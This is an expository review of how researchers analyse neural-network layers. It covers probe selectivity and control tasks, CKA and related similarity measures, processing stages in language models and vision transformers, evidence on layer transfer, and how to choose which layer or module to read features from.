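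Layers can rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe for part of speech was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on the second, and earlier studies had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was 26.0 on the first layer and 31.4 on the second. A word's identity is a strong clue to its part of speech, and the first layer is closer to the words, so its slightly higher accuracy may come from word identity. A probe on an untrained network was nearly as accurate as the one on the second layer, at 96.3%, but its selectivity was only 20.6. Hewitt and Liang leave open which of ELMo's layers represents parts of speech better.

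Control tasks rest on the assumption that success on random tags comes only from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its prompt-based probe was 74.48% accurate on a similar control task and so looked unselective, but a different test in the same study had suggested the opposite. The objection seems right. A representation that makes words easy to identify also makes the control task much easier, so selectivity depends on the layer as well as the probe.

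A control also has to match the shortcut that a probe might take. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes control tasks simply as random labels for inputs, but to test whether a probe memorises words, each word must keep the same random label every time it appears. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to a different shortcut. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the correct answer. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. All 50 main probes beat the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1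 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a ranking score where guessing gives 0.5 and perfection gives 1.

### Comparing layers without matching their units

Two networks with the same design but different random starting weights may use their units in entirely different ways, so comparing unit 5 in one with unit 5 in the other is pointless. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) instead compares which inputs each layer represents similarly.

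Let X be a table of activations with one row for each of n inputs and one column for each unit in a layer. Y is the same kind of table for another layer and the same inputs, possibly with a different number of units. After subtracting each column's average, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. There is an equivalent and more intuitive way to calculate it. The table XXᵀ has an entry for every pair of inputs, which is large when the layer gives the two inputs similar activations. CKA is the cosine similarity between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, each read as one long list of numbers. It ranges from 0 to 1.

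CKA between a layer and a rotated copy of it is exactly 1. If Y = XQ, where Q is a rotation, then YYᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ, because QQᵀ is the identity matrix. In the table of animals, the centred activations are (1.25, −0.25) for the zebra and (−0.75, 1.75) for the tiger, and the entry for that pair in XXᵀ is −1.375. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees changes the activations to (0.71, −1.06) and (0.71, 1.77), but the entry is still −1.375. Yet only the rotated layer has a stripe unit. The random rotation that removed 80% of the concepts detected by network dissection would also leave CKA at 1. A description of one layer's units may therefore not apply to another's, even when CKA between the layers is 1.

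Older measures compare two layers using canonical correlation analysis (CCA). It finds a weighted sum of each layer's units so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Two variants try to reduce the influence of unimportant directions. SVCCA discards directions with little variance before the comparison, and PWCCA gives more weight to the sums that account for more of a layer's activations.

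CCA ignores stretching as well as rotation. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure that does this can't distinguish between layers that have at least as many units as there are inputs, provided that the inputs' activations are linearly independent. They also tested the measures on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer in one network, the most similar layer in another should be the one at the same depth. Linear CKA identified the right layer 99.3% of the time, compared with between 1.4% and 15.1% for the CCA measures. The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure gave useful results.

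Probes and CKA can support each other. When Kornblith and colleagues made a network eight times as deep by repeating its layers, CKA showed that more than half the layers were very similar to the last one. Probe accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, confirming that the later layers added little.

### Where similarity scores fail

CKA can be high even when two layers differ in a way that matters. For example, a layer whose single unit carries only the difference between the two animal units has a CKA of 0.94 with the original layer, although it can no longer distinguish a zebra from a lion. A layer that carries only the sum of the two units, which separates the striped animals from the plain ones, has a CKA of 0.42. The difference scores higher because it varies more over the four animals. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*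 (2024) proves that a component's influence on CKA grows with the square of its variance, so a few high-variance directions can dominate the score even if the task doesn't need them.

The opposite error is also possible. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that adding irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can lower their CKA to nearly zero.

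CKA also depends on the number of inputs. With far fewer inputs than units, even unrelated random activations get a CKA near 1, because the activation vectors for any two inputs are almost at right angles in both layers. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version for this reason. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) compared image models and found that most versions of CKA needed about 10,000 images to give stable results, while one that emphasises close neighbours needed 30,000.

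No measure is clearly the best. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether scores changed in response to alterations that affect what a network can do, such as deleting important directions. CKA and CCA often did poorly, while orthogonal Procrustes did consistently well. Procrustes rotates one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance. The *ReSi* benchmark (2024) compares 24 measures in six kinds of test, and *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which uses that benchmark, describes their performance as very dependent on the task. CKA is still one of the most widely used measures, according to the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025).

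### Stages of processing in language models

A popular account, drawn from layer studies, is that language models process words first, then grammar, then meaning. Much of it comes from studies of BERT, a 2018 model that learns to fill in missing words. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) reports that information became available through BERT's layers in the same order as the steps of older language software: parts of speech, grammatical structure, names, who did what to whom, and finally which expressions refer to the same thing. This order held on average, but individual sentences could depart from it. *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch and a multilingual version, but the useful information for each task was spread over many layers, rising and falling several times.

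For models that predict the next token, the more recent *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) proposes a different division of the layers, into four stages. Early layers join words that were split into pieces. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) gives the example of "Libertarian", which a model receives as "Libert" and "arian". The next layers build features of the text, later ones turn these into candidate predictions, and the last ones remove features that are no longer needed. In the feature-building stage, probe accuracy rises substantially while the prediction of the next token hardly improves, so a probe can find information well before it has much visible effect on the output.

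Other accounts divide the layers differently. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that early layers make rough guesses, favouring common tokens, and later layers revise them. The model settles on function words such as "the" early, but needs more layers to recall a fact. *ShishuLM* (2025) cites a three-stage account, in which the first fifth of the layers mixes information broadly between tokens before the model compresses and then refines it. These accounts may be compatible, since one relies on probes, another on predicted tokens and another on attention, but what counts as a stage then depends partly on what the researcher measures.

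The training objective also affects the pattern. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely a layer spreads its activations over different directions. They took the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, where Z is the table of activations, divided them by their total to get shares pᵢ, and calculated the entropy −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. This is 0 if all the activations lie along one direction, and about 2.3 if they are spread evenly over ten. Models that predict the next token had a marked dip in the middle layers, where a few directions dominated. BERT changed much less with depth. Transformers that generate images piece by piece had the same dip as the language models, which suggests that it comes from the type of training more than from language itself. (Middle layers often gave better features for new tasks than the last layer did.)

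Two recent papers further weaken the idea that language models process syntax before semantics. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) calls this order the emerging consensus but confirms it only partially. In *Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry*, Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher (2026) trained a small network to combine all the layers of a frozen language model for tasks such as recognising emotions. All layers contributed about equally, and giving the small network each layer's position did not help. This counts against the idea that information about meaning is found only in the upper layers, but it doesn't rule out stages, because each layer's residual stream still includes what earlier layers added.

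### Stages of processing in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes tokens. *LSA-PAST* (2026) summarises the standard account of a 12-layer model, in which about the first four layers represent colour, texture and edges, the next four represent parts and whole objects, and the last four represent relations across the whole image.

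Some probe results fit this order. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) probed such a model, trained on ImageNet labels, for object boundaries and for the distance of each part of the scene. Boundaries were easiest to read at layer 5, where the probe's average precision was 0.833, and distance was easiest to read at layer 8. Both were harder to read at layer 12, where average precision for boundaries had fallen to 0.617 and the error for distance had risen by 13%. The study attributes this to the last layer specialising in telling the ImageNet classes apart and discarding geometry. The steady rise that Alain and Bengio found may therefore apply only when the probe's labels are the ones the network was trained to predict.

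*Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that fit less well. In them, vision transformers were fairly uniform from layer to layer and combined information from the whole image early on, unlike convolutional networks. A gap of three layers between two peaks is compatible with these findings, because a peak shows where a property is easiest to read, and the property may be nearly as easy to read in nearby layers.

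Probes can also miss whatever the researcher has no label for. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) manually examined about 6,600 features from all layers of three vision transformers and found the middle layers harder to interpret than the early or late ones. Some features there responded to the narrow space between two objects or to the vanishing point of a scene, and few researchers would think to train a probe for either.

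## How general are the features at each depth?

The experiment in the first section that reused a single layer of an ImageNet network provided early evidence for general features. In *CNN Features off-the-shelf*, Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues (2014) trained linear classifiers on 4,096 activations from a late layer of OverFeat, a convolutional network. They chose tasks that were progressively less similar to the one OverFeat had learned.

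| Target task | Frozen features | With additions | Best earlier system without a deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 73.9 | 77.2 | 71.1 |
| Indoor scenes | 58.4 | 69.0 | 64.0 |
| Bird species | 53.3 | 61.8 | 56.8 |
| Flower species | 74.7 | 86.8 | 80.7 |

The scores are average precision for objects and accuracy for the rest. The additions were cropped and rotated copies of the training images and a simple rescaling of the activations. Without them, the frozen features outperformed the rival systems only on objects, the task closest to ImageNet. But the comparison was somewhat unfair to OverFeat, because the rival bird system used labels for body parts and the rival flower system first cut the flower out of its background.

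Razavian and colleagues also tested each layer in turn on the object task. Accuracy mostly rose with depth, then fell at the last two layers, as expected if those layers were specific to ImageNet. But the rise doesn't show that early layers are less general, because, as with linear probes, information may become easier to use with depth. A fairer test would train new later layers for the new task.

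### Copying the first n layers

Yosinski and colleagues ran that test. They divided the ImageNet classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained an eight-layer convolutional network on each set. Then, for every n from 1 to 7, they copied the first n layers into four more kinds of network and trained these on B:

- The frozen transfer network has copied layers from the network trained on A.
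- The frozen control network has copied layers from the network trained on B itself.
- The fine-tuned transfer and control networks start in the same two ways.

They ran the experiment in both directions and compared the results with the 62.5% accuracy of a base network trained normally on 500 classes.

The control's copied layers come from a network that has already learned the task. With one or two frozen layers, the control matched the base network. With three to six it did worse, especially with four or five. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation. Units in neighbouring layers learn together, so a feature in layer 4 may be useful only in combination with particular features in layer 5. When layer 5 starts again from random weights and layer 4 can't adjust, training fails to find the combination again. At layers 6 and 7 the problem nearly disappeared, probably because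 so little remained to relearn.

The control separates two causes of failure. Suppose the base network scores 62.5%, the frozen control 59.5% and the frozen transfer network 58.5%. The transfer network has lost 4 points, of which 3 come from breaking up co-adapted layers and only 1 from features that are specific to A. Without the control, all 4 points would seem to come from specific features.

Layers 1 and 2 transferred almost perfectly, layer 3 slightly less well, and layers 4 to 7 clearly worse. Broken co-adaptation between layers caused most of the drop at layers 3 to 5, while the features' specificity to the original task caused most of it at layers 6 and 7. The middle layers are therefore more general than their performance when frozen suggests.

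Fine-tuning removed the control's losses. It also raised the transfer networks above the base network, by 1.6 points on average and by 2.1 when they had copied at least five layers. A likely reason is that the transfer networks had learned from both halves of ImageNet, and some benefit of the first half survived 450,000 steps of training on the second. Longer training can't explain the gain, because the fine-tuned controls trained for as long and the transfer networks still beat them by 1.4 points. Each network took nine and a half days to train, so there were few runs per layer, and the averages are more reliable than the differences between neighbouring layers.

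### Dissimilar tasks and random weights

A random split produces two very similar tasks. ImageNet has 13 classes from the cat family, for example, and each half gets about six or seven of them. Yosinski and colleagues therefore made a second split that separated 551 classes of man-made things from 449 classes of natural things. Freezing all seven layers lowered accuracy by about 25 points with this split, compared with 8 for the random split, and the gap between the two splits grew with depth.

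They also froze layers with random weights. Accuracy fell quickly as the first two layers were made random and was close to chance with three or more, so even features from a distant task were much better than random ones. Jarrett and colleagues had earlier found random filters almost as good as learned ones, but in smaller networks and on a smaller dataset. The comparison may understate how well random weights can work, since the network with three random layers failed to train at all, and different settings might have allowed it to train.

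### Measuring generality by similarity

Testing layers this way takes a new training run for every layer and every pair of tasks. In *Neural Networks Trained to Solve Differential Equations Learn General Representations*, Magill, Qureshi and de Haan (2018) tried a method that needs less computation. Their networks calculated the electric potential around a small charge inside a square with grounded edges. Moving the charge sideways can change the task by any amount, which is hard to do with photographs.

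They reasoned that if a layer is general, networks trained on different tasks should learn similar versions of it. They measured similarity with a variant of SVCCA, one of the measures from the last section. Two networks trained on the same task from different random weights have a typical similarity ρ₀, and two trained with the charge in different positions have a similarity ρ. The specificity of a layer is the average of |ρ₀ − ρ| / ρ₀ over the different distances between charges. It is zero if changing the task makes no more difference than changing the random starting weights.

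By this measure, in networks of small and medium width, the first two of the four hidden layers were general and the fourth was specific. The third layer's specificity depended on the network's width, falling from about 5% with 8 units per layer to about 2% with 16.

Magill and colleagues repeated part of the study by copying and freezing layers, with the same kind of control as before. The ratio of the transfer network's loss to the control's was about 5 for the first two layers, which was within the variation between runs. For the third layer, it fell from 64 to 18 as the width rose from 8 to 16, and for the fourth it was about 100,000. The transfer tests agreed with the similarity scores but took hundreds of hours, while the scores took 15 minutes to compute once the original networks existed.

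The agreement is encouraging, partly because CCA measures did so badly at matching layers between image classifiers. These networks were small, and the researchers could sample as many inputs as they wanted, which avoids one known weakness of CCA. But they used transfer to check only four widths and one pair of charge positions. In the widest networks, the second and third layers appeared to become more specific again, possibly because training had stopped too early.

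Fine-tuned transfer brought no improvement here, unlike on ImageNet. That would make sense if the improvement on ImageNet came from training on extra images, because extra data wouldn't help a network that already has unlimited training points.

### How much of the benefit comes from features?

A pretrained network can help on a new task even if the task doesn't need its features. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) studied medical images, where it was standard to start from a network pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet photographs usually have one clear subject, whereas a doctor diagnosing eye disease looks for tiny red dots in a photograph of the retina.

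Pretraining made almost no difference for networks trained on about 250,000 retina photographs. ResNet-50 reached an AUC of 96.7% starting from pretrained weights and 96.4% starting from random ones. Small convolutional networks, some only a twentieth of its size, reached about 96% either way. On chest X-rays, pretraining helped with some conditions and hurt with others.

With only 5,000 retina photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. But two smaller networks scored 93.6% when trained from random weights, and pretraining added at most 0.3 points to that. Much of the apparent benefit therefore came from compensating for a network that was too large for the data.

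Raghu and colleagues also tested an initialization that keeps the scale of the pretrained weights but none of the learned filters. For each layer, they drew random weights with the same mean and variance as the pretrained weights. The table gives the AUC of ResNet-50 on the retina task.

| Training images | Ordinary random weights | Random weights at the pretrained scale | Pretrained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
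| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, scale alone accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained from pretraining. It also made training faster.

Some pretrained features did speed up training. When Raghu and colleagues copied only the first part of the pretrained network, the first layer gave the largest gain, and the benefit of copying further layers soon tailed off. They got the same effect by filling the first layer with edge detectors generated from a formula, so the features reused there were simple enough to make by hand. Even these features aren't universal. A small network trained from scratch on retina photographs didn't appear to learn the usual Gabor edge detectors, and when it started with pretrained ones, it erased some of them.

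Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, cut each target image into equal blocks and shuffled them, using block sizes from large down to a single pixel. Shuffling destroys shapes and textures but keeps the pixel values. If pretraining helps only through visual features, its advantage should vanish as the blocks shrink.

The advantage in accuracy shrank for photographs and clip art but showed no such pattern for quick sketches, which look least like ImageNet. Pretrained networks also kept learning quickly as the blocks shrank, while networks with random starting weights slowed drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that reused features matter a great deal when the images are similar, but that part of the benefit comes from low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values. Their test can't easily distinguish this from the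 effect of weight scale, which would also survive shuffling.

Experiments that started from networks at different stages of pretraining gave another sign of two separate benefits. The gain in training speed levelled off after about 10 rounds of pretraining, but accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until about round 60.

Evidence about where reuse happens is harder to interpret. On chest X-rays, Neyshabur and colleagues found that the CKA between a fine-tuned ResNet-50 and its pretrained starting point fell from 0.62 at the first layer to 0.05 at the last stage, which fits the idea that networks keep their early features and replace the later ones. But Raghu and colleagues had found that the lowest layers of a large network barely change in training even when they start from random weights. A layer may therefore stay the same because its features are useful, or only because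 the network is large enough to learn the task without changing them. Neyshabur and colleagues also disturbed the weights of each part of the network and found that later parts were generally more sensitive, though the first layer was sensitive too.

### Transfer between tasks with nothing in common

Yu and Guth (2026), in *Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks*, removed shared features from the experiment. They gave the small photographs of CIFAR-10 random labels, so that a network could only memorise them, and then had it memorise a different set of random labels for the same images. After a warm-up of about five epochs (passes through the training set), each further epoch on the first set of labels saved about one epoch on the second. Over a range of training lengths, pretraining on images of random coloured pixels worked even better, with an epoch saving more than one epoch on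 the photographs.

To find the source of the effect, Yu and Guth kept one kind of pretrained weight and reset the rest. Keeping only the last layer preserved much of the benefit, but its weights had grown to almost 24 times their original size, and scaling them back removed the benefit. Keeping only the convolutional layers also preserved much of the benefit, and rescaling those weights made hardly any difference, so their structure must have helped. Part of what helped was their covariance, meaning which weights tend to be large or small together across a layer's filters.

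This shows that a network can benefit from pretraining without sharing any recognisable feature with the target task, and that weight scale explains only some of that benefit. But the finding covers only how fast a small network memorises. Yosinski and colleagues measured accuracy on new images, so features are still needed to explain their results.

### What carries over in a transformer

In a transformer, one can copy some parts of every block without the rest. Earlier work had suggested that the attention patterns of a pretrained vision transformer (which patches attend to which) were enough to recover the full benefit of pretraining. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, repeated the test with 20 pretrained networks from 11 families. They transferred the attention patterns to a standard vision transformer with otherwise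 random weights and trained it on ImageNet. Attention from seven families helped, by up to 13.9 points, but attention from the other four left the new network up to 5.1 points below one trained from scratch.

They also compared attention weights with feedforward weights. In this comparison, they kept training all the weights after copying them. The table shows ImageNet accuracy for copies from three pretrained networks.

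| Weights copied | DeiT-S | DINOv2-S | CLIP-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 65.3% | 70.3% |
| Attention only | 71.7% | 63.7% | 69.4% |
| Feedforward only | 77.7% | 69.2% | 74.7% |

Copying feedforward weights helped in every case, and always more than copying attention weights. Copying both from DINOv2-S gave 71.0%, so its attention weights added 1.8 points when the matching feedforward weights were also copied, but subtracted 1.6 points when they weren't. This resembles the co-adaptation Yosinski and colleagues found between layers, although here it is between two parts of the same block.

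Qin and colleagues trace the failures to differences in architecture. The four families have components that the standard network lacks, such as a learned rescaling of each module's output. Adding these components with random weights fixed all four failures, even though the components alone made training from scratch slightly worse. *Copy the Same, Distill the Difference* (2026) reports a similar result for vision transformers that use a form of attention that needs less computation. Copied attention weights could do worse than random ones, while copied feedforward weights provided most of the benefit of pretraining.

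Yosinski and colleagues could ignore this problem because their two networks had the same design. In general, whether a feature transfers depends on the network that receives it as well as on the two tasks.

### The relation between base and target task

The split into man-made and natural classes showed that more distant tasks share less, but it is hard to control the distance between tasks with ImageNet. Mohamud and Brink (2025), in *An empirical study of task and feature correlations*, built images from two digits placed side by side. They trained the base network to name the left digit, then retrained only its output layer to name the right digit, and varied how often the two digits matched.

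Accuracy on the right digit rose steadily with the correlation between the two tasks. Even with no correlation, when representing the right digit could not help with the base task, accuracy was considerably higher than the 10% expected from guessing. One reason is that the network starts with random weights on the whole image, and training on the left digit never fully removes the ones it doesn't need. But when Mohamud and Brink set the weights on the right half of the image to zero before training a fully connected network, accuracy on the right digit was still about 49% with two handwritten digits, because training changed the zeros slightly. A layer can therefore seem general partly because of weights that its training task didn't need, just as a probe can succeed on a network that has learned nothing.

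Mohamud and Brink also tested real photographs. A network trained to tell dogs from cats was very accurate, without retraining, at telling camels from beds and cattle from beds. They suggest this is because dogs, camels and cattle often appear outdoors, while cats and beds often appear indoors. On two tasks with no such connection, coffee against coins and coffee against bread, the unchanged network did slightly worse than chance. Retraining the output layer improved its accuracy on both.

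The result below chance doesn't mean that the features were harmful, because choosing the opposite pairing of "dog" with coffee or coins would have turned a score slightly below 50% into one slightly above it. The result does show that a network can look useful or useless depending on a coincidence in the photographs. Mohamud and Brink also guessed the correlations in this part of the study by common sense, without measuring how often each object appeared outdoors.

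Transferred features can be harmful if the tasks differ enough. *Phase Transitions in Transfer Learning for High-Dimensional Perceptrons* (2021) analyses transfer between two related tasks in a very simple kind of network, where the effect can be calculated exactly. As the tasks become more similar, transfer changes from harmful to helpful at a sharp threshold. The change may be less sharp in real networks, but this could explain why a modest change of target task sometimes reverses whether transfer helps or harms.

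The target data also affects how many layers stay mostly unchanged during fine-tuning. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) used CKA to compare medical networks before and after fine-tuning. On CT scans, the low and middle layers changed little and the highest layers changed a lot. On MRI scans, layers at all depths changed a lot, except for some of the lowest layers in a few cases.

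A similar pattern appears when the network stays frozen. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that using an intermediate layer instead of the last one made little difference on CIFAR-10 but helped substantially on simple sketches, which differ much more from the photographs used in pretraining. The base task also affects which layers are most useful. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) found the most useful features near the end of vision transformers trained only on ImageNet, whereas in CLIP the middle layers were competitive.

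## Which layer should a new task read from?

Engineers who reuse a frozen network usually take features from its last layer. This makes sense for a network with a single task. When Alain and Bengio probed the layers of an image classifier, the probes' accuracy rose almost steadily towards the last layer. But the probes predicted the same classes the network was trained to predict, so the result may not hold for a new task.

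A new task may need information that the last layer lacks, because training only pushes that layer to hold what the training objective requires. Suppose a network learns to separate striped animals from plain ones using the two units in the first section's table, and its last layer passes on only their sum. The sum is enough for the original task, but it is 4 for both the zebra and the tiger, so no classifier that reads the last layer can tell them apart. One layer earlier, a threshold on unit 1 separates them, because its activation is 3 for the zebra and 1 for the tiger.

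If a new task reads from too early a layer, the network may not yet have computed the features the task needs, so the best layer is a compromise between early and late.

### The middle layers of language models

Skean and colleagues took embeddings, single vectors that each represent a whole text, from every layer of several language models. They tested them on 32 tasks from a public benchmark, including classifying texts, grouping them without labels, and reordering search results. The models included next-token predictors, BERT, which fills in missing words, and Mamba, which processes text without attention. On nearly every task, at least one intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement was 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

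They base their explanation on the dip they found in models that predict the next token, where a few directions dominate the middle layers' activations. They argue that these layers have discarded low-level noise but keep information that the last layers lose as they specialise in predicting the next token. In one small model, Pythia-410M, several measures of a layer's activations correlated strongly with its performance on the tasks. One was curvature, which is how sharply the activations change direction from one token to the next.

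This evidence is weaker than it looks because many quantities change gradually with depth, so any two of them will tend to correlate across the layers of one model. The dip can't be the whole explanation, because BERT and Mamba had much flatter profiles than Pythia, yet their intermediate layers also beat their last ones.

### The tunnel in image classifiers

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk and colleagues (2023) gave a different account of late layers. They found that sufficiently deep image classifiers divide into two parts. The earlier layers build features from which a linear classifier can separate the classes. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, compress those features and add little accuracy. On images unlike the training data, the tunnel makes the features worse. The tunnel's length depends on the network's capacity relative to the difficulty of its task. The very deep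 network that Kornblith and colleagues studied fits this description, since its probes stopped improving less than halfway through.

Compressed layers transfer well in Pythia, where they are in the middle of the network, but badly in an image classifier, where they are at the end. An engineer therefore can't choose a layer by how compressed it is. The choice depends on whether the layer has discarded noise or information that the new task needs.

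### Distribution shift in vision transformers

Skean and colleagues also probed five vision transformers on ImageNet. In four of them, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer. In the fifth, AIM, it peaked in the middle. AIM learns to predict an image piece by piece, much as a language model predicts text. The researchers concluded that this kind of training gives intermediate layers their advantage, and that ordinary vision transformers don't show it.

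Odonnat, Feofanov and colleagues (2026), in *Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, pointed out that this test could not show what happens under distribution shift, because those networks' pretraining data included ImageNet. They took an ordinary vision transformer with 86 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet, and probed it on 11 other datasets, including flowers, pets, sketches, and small photographs with added blur or noise. On the datasets furthest from the pretraining images, the late layers did worse than the middle ones. When the researchers fine-tuned the network on each dataset before probing it, the last layer did best.

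They couldn't directly measure how far each dataset was from the pretraining images, so they ordered the datasets by the fine-tuned network's accuracy on them. That order partly reflects how hard the images are to recognise. But difficulty alone can't explain why the last layer became the best after fine-tuning, because the images were the same before and after. The result is good evidence that the last layer's advantage on ImageNet came from the test data matching the pretraining data, although it covers only one network.

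### Choosing a place within the block

A transformer block computes several things in turn, but most studies of depth look only at its final output, the residual stream. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, a larger study by some of the same researchers, compares eight places in every block. Two of them matter most. One is the feedforward input, which is the residual stream after the attention layer has added to it and a normalisation step has rescaled it. The other is the feedforward activations, which are the transformer's neurons.

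The study trained over 144,000 linear probes. The vision experiments tested 15 models, with 22 million to 7 billion parameters, on each of 18 datasets. The language experiments covered nine models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. For each input, the researchers averaged the activations over all image patches or text tokens.

They compared every place with the usual choice, the residual stream at the last layer. If acc(ℓ, m) is the test accuracy at layer ℓ and module m, the gain at that place is

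g(ℓ, m) = acc(ℓ, m) − acc(last layer, residual stream).

From this they defined three quantities:

- The layer gain is the largest g when the module is always the residual stream and the layer can vary.
- The module gain is the largest g when the layer is always the last and the module can vary.
- The joint gain is the largest g when both can vary.

Here is an invented example with two layers and two modules.

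| | Layer 12 | Layer 24 (last) |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 72% | 70% |
| Feedforward activations | 76% | 73% |

Choosing only the layer gains 2 points, choosing only the module gains 3, and choosing both together gains 6. Someone who chose the layer first, using only the residual stream, would find layer 12 but miss 4 of the 6 points.

In the vision models, choosing the layer and module together gained up to about 10 points, and the choice of module generally helped more than the choice of layer. The feedforward activations were part of the best combination in 64.8% of the 270 cases, compared with 9.3% for the feedforward input and 5.9% for the residual stream. In the language models, choosing both gained up to about 4 points. The choice of layer helped at least as much as the choice of module in all but one model, and the best combination included the feedforward input in all but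 one model.

The greater width of the feedforward activations can't fully explain why they did so well. The first feedforward matrix already expands its input to that width, but because the matrix is linear, a linear classifier can't read anything from the matrix's output that it couldn't read from the matrix's input. Only the nonlinear function that follows can make new properties linearly readable. Odonnat and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. On sketches, their probes reached 33.1% on the feedforward input, 31.1% after the first matrix, 34.9% after the nonlinear function and 28.5% after the second matrix, which reduces the width again.

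Normalisation may explain why the feedforward input works better than the residual stream in language models. Suppose one token has activations (1, 0) and another has (0, 100). Their average is (0.5, 50), in which the first token hardly counts. If each token is first scaled to length 1, the average is (0.5, 0.5), and both count equally.

### Two fixed rules

The researchers proposed two simple rules: reading the feedforward activations at the last layer for vision models, and the feedforward input 60% of the way through the network for language models. The table shows how much of the joint gain each approach recovered on average.

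| What the probe reads | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at its best layer | 31.9% | 39.3% |
| The place given by the fixed rule | 41.9% | 86.0% |
| The same module as the rule, at its best layer | 78.1% | 99.8% |

The language rule raised average accuracy by 2.4 points across the nine models. Reading the residual stream at the same depth was less reliable. It lowered the smallest Llama 3 model's accuracy by 1.1 points, while the rule raised it by 2.0. With the rule, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 matched GritLM-7B, the second-best embedding model on the same benchmark when the benchmark was published.

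The vision rule is less dependable. It did better than the usual choice in 63.7% of the 270 cases, and the same or worse in the rest. For the 307-million-parameter model in each family, the average improvement ranged from 0.4 points for DINOv3 to 2.3 points for a transformer trained on class labels.

The figures of 42% and 86% are hard to compare because the joint gain for vision came from choosing the best place separately for every dataset, whereas the gain for language came from averaging accuracy over all 24 tasks and choosing one place per model. A fixed rule can more easily match one choice per model than a new choice for every dataset, so the language rule would probably recover a smaller share of the gain if the best place were chosen separately for each task. The language rule improved accuracy for 77.8% of model-task pairs.

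The vision rule also conflicts with the earlier study, in which Odonnat and colleagues found that feedforward activations were the best choice in intermediate layers when the shift was large, but that their accuracy fell sharply in the last layers. One difference is that Odonnat and colleagues read the special token that vision transformers often add to represent the whole image, whereas the larger study left that token out and averaged the patches. Averaging may also have inflated some of the larger study's gains, because a network trained to predict from the special token may have a poor patch average at the last layer. The rule is therefore safest with averaged patches and needs testing before use with the special token.

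### Why the best possible choice overstates the gain

All three gains are oracle figures, meaning that the layer was chosen using the test results. An engineer with a new task doesn't have those results, and picking the highest of many scores also favors scores that are high partly by chance.

A network with 24 blocks and eight modules per block has 192 places to probe. Suppose a classifier at any of them had a true accuracy of 80%. On a test set of 1,000 images, each score would vary by about 1.3 points by chance, and the highest of 192 independent scores would typically be above 83%. The oracle's gain would then be more than 3 points, even though no place was better than any other. Real scores are less independent, because all the probes are tested on the same images, and larger test sets reduce the error further. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain gains of 8 or 10 points, but it could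 explain many small ones.

The same caution applies, less strongly, to the fixed rules. The researchers chose the rules after seeing which places did best on the test data, then measured them on the same models and datasets. A single rule applied to 270 cases can't benefit much from luck in any one of them. But the results don't show how well the rules work on other model families, or on tasks other than classification.

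### Does the gain grow with distance?

The larger study defines a dataset's transfer difficulty as the average error of the usual probe over all 15 vision models. The joint gain rose with this difficulty (rank correlation 0.87). The researchers take this as evidence that the choice of layer and module matters more when the new images differ more from the pretraining data.

Part of the correlation is unavoidable. A probe that is already right on 99.6% of flower pictures can't gain more than 0.4 points, while one that is right on 60% of drawings can gain up to 40. Measuring the gain as the share of errors removed can reverse the trend. For the transformer trained on class labels, reading from the best place reduced the error on flowers from 10.1% to 4.7%, which removed about half the mistakes. On RxRx1, a set of cell images, it reduced the error from 97.9% to 95.2%, which removed only about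 3%.

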